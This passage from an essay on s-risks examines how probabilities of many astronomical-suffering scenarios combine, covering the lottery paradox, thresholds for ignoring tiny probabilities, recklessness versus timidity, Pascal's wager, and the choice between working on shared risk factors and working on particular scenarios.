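Daniel and Christiano judged the total chance directly, by comparing it with the chance of extinction. The three-input formula calculates it from separate estimates, each of which can be checked against its own evidence. Ord did this kind of check when he compared his 50% estimate for highly intelligent AI with surveys of experts and the public. But small errors in the separate estimates can accumulate, and unpacking the total into scenarios can inflate the estimated probabilities of those listed. Direct judgement avoids these problems, but critics can examine only the final number.

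A forecaster can use each method to test the other if she writes down both answers before comparing them. Suppose she directly estimates the total at 0.1% but gets 3% from the middle inputs. If she keeps c at 50%, her direct estimate implies that all scenarios together have only a 0.2% chance once the prerequisites hold. She can then ask whether a civilisation with the means to cause astronomical suffering, and no strong wish to prevent it, would avoid it 998 times out of 1,000. If she doesn't think so, her direct estimate was too low, or she has set c too high.

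The test also works on a high estimate. If she judges the total to be 20%, with c at 50% and L at 2%, then U has to be about 39%. She would need a reason to expect unlisted scenarios to be about twenty times as likely as all the listed ones together, and it may be easier to lower the 20% than to find one.

Subtracting the total probability of listed scenarios from a direct estimate is an unreliable way to measure the chance of unlisted ones. In a discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, forum users compared Metaculus forecasts for separate catastrophes, which added up to 14%, with a forecast for any catastrophe. The second figure should be higher because it includes catastrophes that nobody had named. But different people had answered each question, and the sum counts a future with two catastrophes twice. The difference therefore mixes unnamed catastrophes with overlaps and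 disagreements between forecasters, and it can even be negative.

One person can avoid some of these problems by dividing all possible futures into groups that don't overlap. For the middle illustration, she might give 15% to futures where civilisation ends early, 20% to those where it never gains the necessary technology, and 15% to those where it gains the technology and cares enough to prevent vast suffering. The prerequisites hold in the remaining 50%, which she has to divide into 47% without astronomical suffering and 3% with it. Most of the disagreement about s-risks concerns that last division, and someone who thinks 47% is too high can say which futures they would move out of that group.

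## What a sum of small probabilities means for decisions

A 3% chance of astronomical suffering could come from one scenario with that probability or from hundreds that each look negligible. Many people would take the first case seriously but dismiss the second by considering each scenario separately.

### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg imagined a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which wins. Suppose it is reasonable to believe anything that is more than 99% likely. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it is reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. But together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

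Makinson concludes in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* that joining uncertain conclusions with "and" is unreliable, though he partly defends the practice as a "lossy" rule. Boole's inequality limits the loss, because the chance that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the chances that its parts are false. Suppose someone accepts any claim that is at least 95% likely. They can accept the conjunction of five claims that are each 99% likely, because it is at least 95% likely itself. They might not be able to accept a conjunction of six, which is only guaranteed to be 94% likely.

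If fifty scenarios each have a 1% probability, a reader can be 99% confident that any given one won't happen. The chance that none of them happens is only 60.5% if they are independent, but 99% if they can only occur together. Dismissing scenarios one at a time is therefore a serious mistake when they have separate causes, but a minor one when they nearly always occur together.

A lottery is an imperfect comparison because some ticket has to win, whereas astronomical suffering may never happen. The preface paradox, which Makinson introduced in 1965, is closer. An author has checked and believes every claim in her book, but she knows from experience that the book probably contains a mistake somewhere. Philosophers have debated the lottery paradox for over fifty years (Douven, *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*), but their debate is about when to believe something. Somebody deciding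 what to do about s-risks can skip that question and use the probabilities directly.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Weighing outcomes by their probabilities causes trouble when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are enormous. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. He is almost certainly lying, but if he promises enough, the expected value of paying him is positive. One way to justify refusing is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero, which Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century for a similar puzzle.

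Supporters of this idea disagree about the threshold. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) reports that the naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested about one in 2 quadrillion. The Center for Reducing Suffering observes that any choice feels somewhat arbitrary.

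A more serious problem is that the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1% would ignore each of 1,000 independent scenarios at 0.1%, although the chance that at least one occurs is 63%. If she grouped the same scenarios together as "astronomical suffering", she would have to take that 63% into account.

All three of those thresholds are far below 1%, but a risk can still be divided finely enough that each part falls below them. Kosonen gives the example of extinction by an asteroid between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. Even Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century, spread evenly, is about one in 219,000 per day, which both Buffon and Condorcet would have ignored.

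### Repairs and their costs

Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if nobody would prefer one to the other. This prevents people from splitting a scenario into equally bad variants. But futures with slightly different amounts of suffering would still count as different outcomes, so each could fall below the threshold even if their combined probability was high.

She also examines several versions of the rule itself:

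| Version | What it ignores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Outcomes below the threshold | It ranks a tiny chance of a prize no higher than no chance at all |
| Lexical | The same outcomes, except to break ties | It can favour an option that is never better and sometimes worse |
| State | Improbable circumstances, instead of improbable outcomes | Depending on the details, it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, or make the same mistake as the lexical version |
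| Tail | The best and worst outcomes, up to the threshold at each end | It can lead people to pay for something they already have |

Tail discounting suits a long list of scenarios best, because it adds up their probabilities before ignoring anything. It ignores a bad outcome only if the chance of something at least as bad is below the threshold. Suppose s-risks are the worst possible futures and the threshold is 1%. If the total probability of s-risks is 63%, the rule ignores only the worst 1 of those 63 percentage points. If the total is 3%, it ignores the worst third, and if the total is 0.5%, it ignores all s-risks.

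One of Kosonen's examples, with the threshold set at 1.5%, shows the drawback of tail discounting. A woman holds a ticket that has a 98% chance of paying $1. Otherwise, a coin toss decides whether she wins $1 or loses $1 million. The chance of the loss is 1%, which is below the threshold, so she ignores it and values the ticket as if it were sure to pay $1.

She then learns that if the coin toss takes place, she will be free to walk away with nothing. She knows she would, because by then her chance of losing $1 million would be 50%. Looking ahead, however, she thinks walking away would make her ticket worse, since it would pay $1 only 98% of the time. She is therefore willing to pay a small fee to give up that freedom, and ends up with the ticket she already had, minus the fee. She would do the same if the possible loss were a trillion dollars. By the same reasoning, she would accept a 1%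 chance of astronomical suffering for a trivial benefit.

### Recklessness and timidity

Giving up thresholds also leads to strange conclusions. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them his chance of getting any extra life is below one in 10^21, and he dies almost at once.

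Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for comparing such gambles has one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, and prefers a minute chance of something good enough to any certain benefit.
- It is timid, and at some point refuses a slightly riskier gamble however much larger the prize is.
- It is non-transitive, meaning that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

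The same choice arises for suffering. A reckless theory implies that it is better to suffer for a thousand years for certain than to face a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for some much longer period. A timid theory can avoid this by limiting how bad suffering can be. But once 10^10 people suffering for a year is close to that limit, raising the number to 10^80 hardly matters. The theory could then imply that an even chance of that increase is worth accepting in return for an even chance that one person has a second enjoyable day.

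Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about suffering, and the example supports them. Tail discounting is extremely timid near its threshold. It treats 10^80 people suffering for a year, with a probability just below the threshold, as no worse than one person suffering for an hour with a probability just above it.

### Pascal's wager

Pascal argued that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely the reward is. Critics compare concern about s-risks to this wager. Baumann replies that people often call an argument Pascalian when the probability isn't tiny, a mistake called the "Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy". Large stakes alone don't make an argument Pascalian, since people routinely prepare for disasters that have a 1% chance of happening.

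If the total probability of astronomical suffering is anywhere near the published estimates, it exceeds all three thresholds. Baumann's lower limit of 0.1% is ten times Buffon's threshold, which is the highest of the three. Someone could therefore accept all three thresholds and still take astronomical suffering seriously, as long as they applied them to the total probability rather than to each scenario.

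The comparison applies again if the total is tiny, as it would be with five scenarios at one in a billion each. Calling the scenarios disjunctive doesn't change that, and anyone who worries about them has to defend acting on tiny probabilities.

It can also return when the total is large, because one person's chance of preventing the disaster may still be tiny. In an example about extinction, Kosonen uses an estimate that giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk by one in 10 billion. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2020) finds that, on some plausible views of the world, the case for interventions aimed at the far future in general depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

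Kosonen answers with the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. Many defence systems could fire at it, each with a tiny chance of success, and if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires. Kosonen suggests that people should therefore consider what they could achieve together. By her conservative estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000.

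That is enough to pass Condorcet's threshold but still not Buffon's. Kosonen acknowledges that thinking collectively also has a strange consequence. Whether an operator should fire would depend on how many other people had similar systems, even people far away whom she could not influence. Still, the asteroid story is a good reason not to judge each contribution to a shared project separately.

### What preventing one scenario achieves

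Removing a scenario lowers the total only in futures where that scenario would have occurred and none of the others would. The drop therefore depends on how the scenarios are related. For fifty scenarios at 1% each:

| How the scenarios are related | Total | Drop if one is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 50% | 1 percentage point |
| Independent | 39.5% | 0.61 points |
| All need a prerequisite with a 10% chance | 9.9% | 0.006 points |
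| All occur together or not at all | 1% | None |

In the second row, there is a 61.1% chance that none of the other 49 scenarios occurs, so the chance that the one being removed would have occurred alone is 1% of 61.1%, or 0.61%. In the third row, a future that meets the prerequisite has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding the other 49, so removing one scenario would rarely prevent astronomical suffering.

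Halving the probability of that prerequisite, from 10% to 5%, lowers the total from 9.9% to 5.0%. Without changing that probability, getting the total below 5% would require eliminating 44 of the fifty scenarios.

These figures treat a future in which five scenarios occur as no worse than a future in which one does. Somebody who wants to minimise suffering should look at expected suffering, which is a sum over scenarios. Suppose each scenario would add one unit of suffering whether or not the others occurred. Expected suffering is then 0.5 units in every row of the table, and removing any one scenario lowers it by 0.01 units, or 2%. With the shared prerequisite, the same removal lowers the total probability that at least one scenario occurs by less than 0.1% of its original value, a much smaller proportional reduction.

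Halving the prerequisite's probability halves expected suffering, as removing 25 scenarios would. The advantage over removing one scenario is still large, but it is 25 to 1 instead of nearly 900 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the amounts of suffering expected from each scenario can be added together. If the scenarios need the same limited energy or computing power, preventing cruel simulations might leave more resources for suffering algorithms, and the gain would be smaller.

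### Risk factors and robust strategies

Baumann argues for working on conditions that many scenarios share in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*. He considers individual scenarios highly speculative and borrows the idea of a risk factor from disaster prevention. A risk factor doesn't cause a disaster by itself but makes disasters likelier or worse, as poor government can when an earthquake strikes. He names four:

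- advanced technology, especially the ability to settle space
- too little effort to prevent s-risks, whether from ignorance, competition or indifference
- weak security and law enforcement against those who want to cause harm
- polarisation between groups with very different values

A risk factor can matter a great deal even if astronomical suffering is possible without it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of severe polarisation, which would raise the probability of each of fifty scenarios from 0.2% to 1.8%. Each scenario then has an average probability of 1%, and if they are otherwise independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 34.6%. Halving the chance of polarisation lowers this to 22.1%, a drop of 12.5 percentage points. Removing one scenario instead lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

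Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors is more than four times as bad as a world with one, because good conditions elsewhere can partly compensate for a single factor. For example, even mild concern for suffering might prevent much of it if political institutions reached fair compromises. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and each factor triples it. With all four factors the risk is 8.1%, and removing one lowers it by 5.4 points. With only one factor, removing it lowers the risk by 0.2 points. On this view, work on any factor is most valuable when all the others are present.

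But some factors are poor targets. All the scenarios that people might cause depend on advanced technology, yet Baumann warns that trying to stop progress would create conflict with everyone who wants its benefits. Other changes could reduce some risks and increase others. He notes that greater compassion should reduce harm from indifference but might increase the risk of deliberate harm. Strong military defences might prevent invasions but also protect a regime that tortures its own population.

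Unknown scenarios are another reason for broad work. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann credits Magnus Vinding with the point that betting on specific scenarios overlooks ways things could go wrong that nobody has thought of. So someone can believe that the worst outcomes account for most expected suffering and still prefer robust strategies, which help across many scenarios.

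In the middle illustration of the total, unlisted scenarios were twice as likely as listed ones, so preventing every listed scenario would lower the total only from 3.0% to 2.0%. Making the prerequisites a third less likely would lower it by the same amount, without anyone having to identify the scenarios. This assumes that unlisted scenarios also need the prerequisites, and DiGiovanni's doubts about judging effects on unknown outcomes apply here. Still, greater concern for suffering seems more likely to help against an unforeseen danger than a rule about one kind of simulation.

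### The case for targeting particular scenarios

Changing a condition that many scenarios share could prevent more suffering than removing one scenario, but it may be far harder. If fifty equally harmful scenarios all depend on a condition with a 10% probability, removing one scenario prevents as much expected suffering as lowering that probability to 9.8%. If the condition is that powerful people don't care enough about suffering, even that small change might require influencing whole societies for generations. A field with fewer than 50 people could have a better chance of removing one scenario by solving a technical problem.

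Baumann accepts this and writes that, in principle, people should judge a project by how much suffering it prevents across all scenarios, weighted by probability. He sees as much reason to focus on the scenarios people can influence as on those with the most suffering.

Scenarios may also differ enormously in scale. If one of the fifty would cause a hundred units of suffering and the others one unit each, the large scenario would account for about two-thirds of expected suffering. Removing it would prevent more suffering than halving the probability of the prerequisite would.

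Nobody knows whether expected suffering is that concentrated. Baumann suggests treating the amount of future suffering as the product of many independent factors, which gives a lognormal distribution. The share of expected suffering due to the worst 1% of outcomes then depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the amount. This share is about 9% when σ is 1, 37% when it is 2, and 75% when it is 3. Baumann finds moderate support in other fields for concentrating on the worst cases. For instance, war deaths are very unevenly distributed, and police forces spend much, but not all, of their budgets on the worst crimes. He recommends giving a significant fraction of resources to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

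Timing can also favour targeted work. Societies usually deal with dangers as they arise, but Baumann thinks some s-risks may be impossible to prevent by the time the suffering begins. One precaution he mentions is a surrogate goal, a harmless target that designers give an AI system so that anyone trying to extort it will threaten that target instead of causing real suffering. The designers would have to add this goal before the system faced its first serious threat, possibly long before broader efforts had changed society's values.
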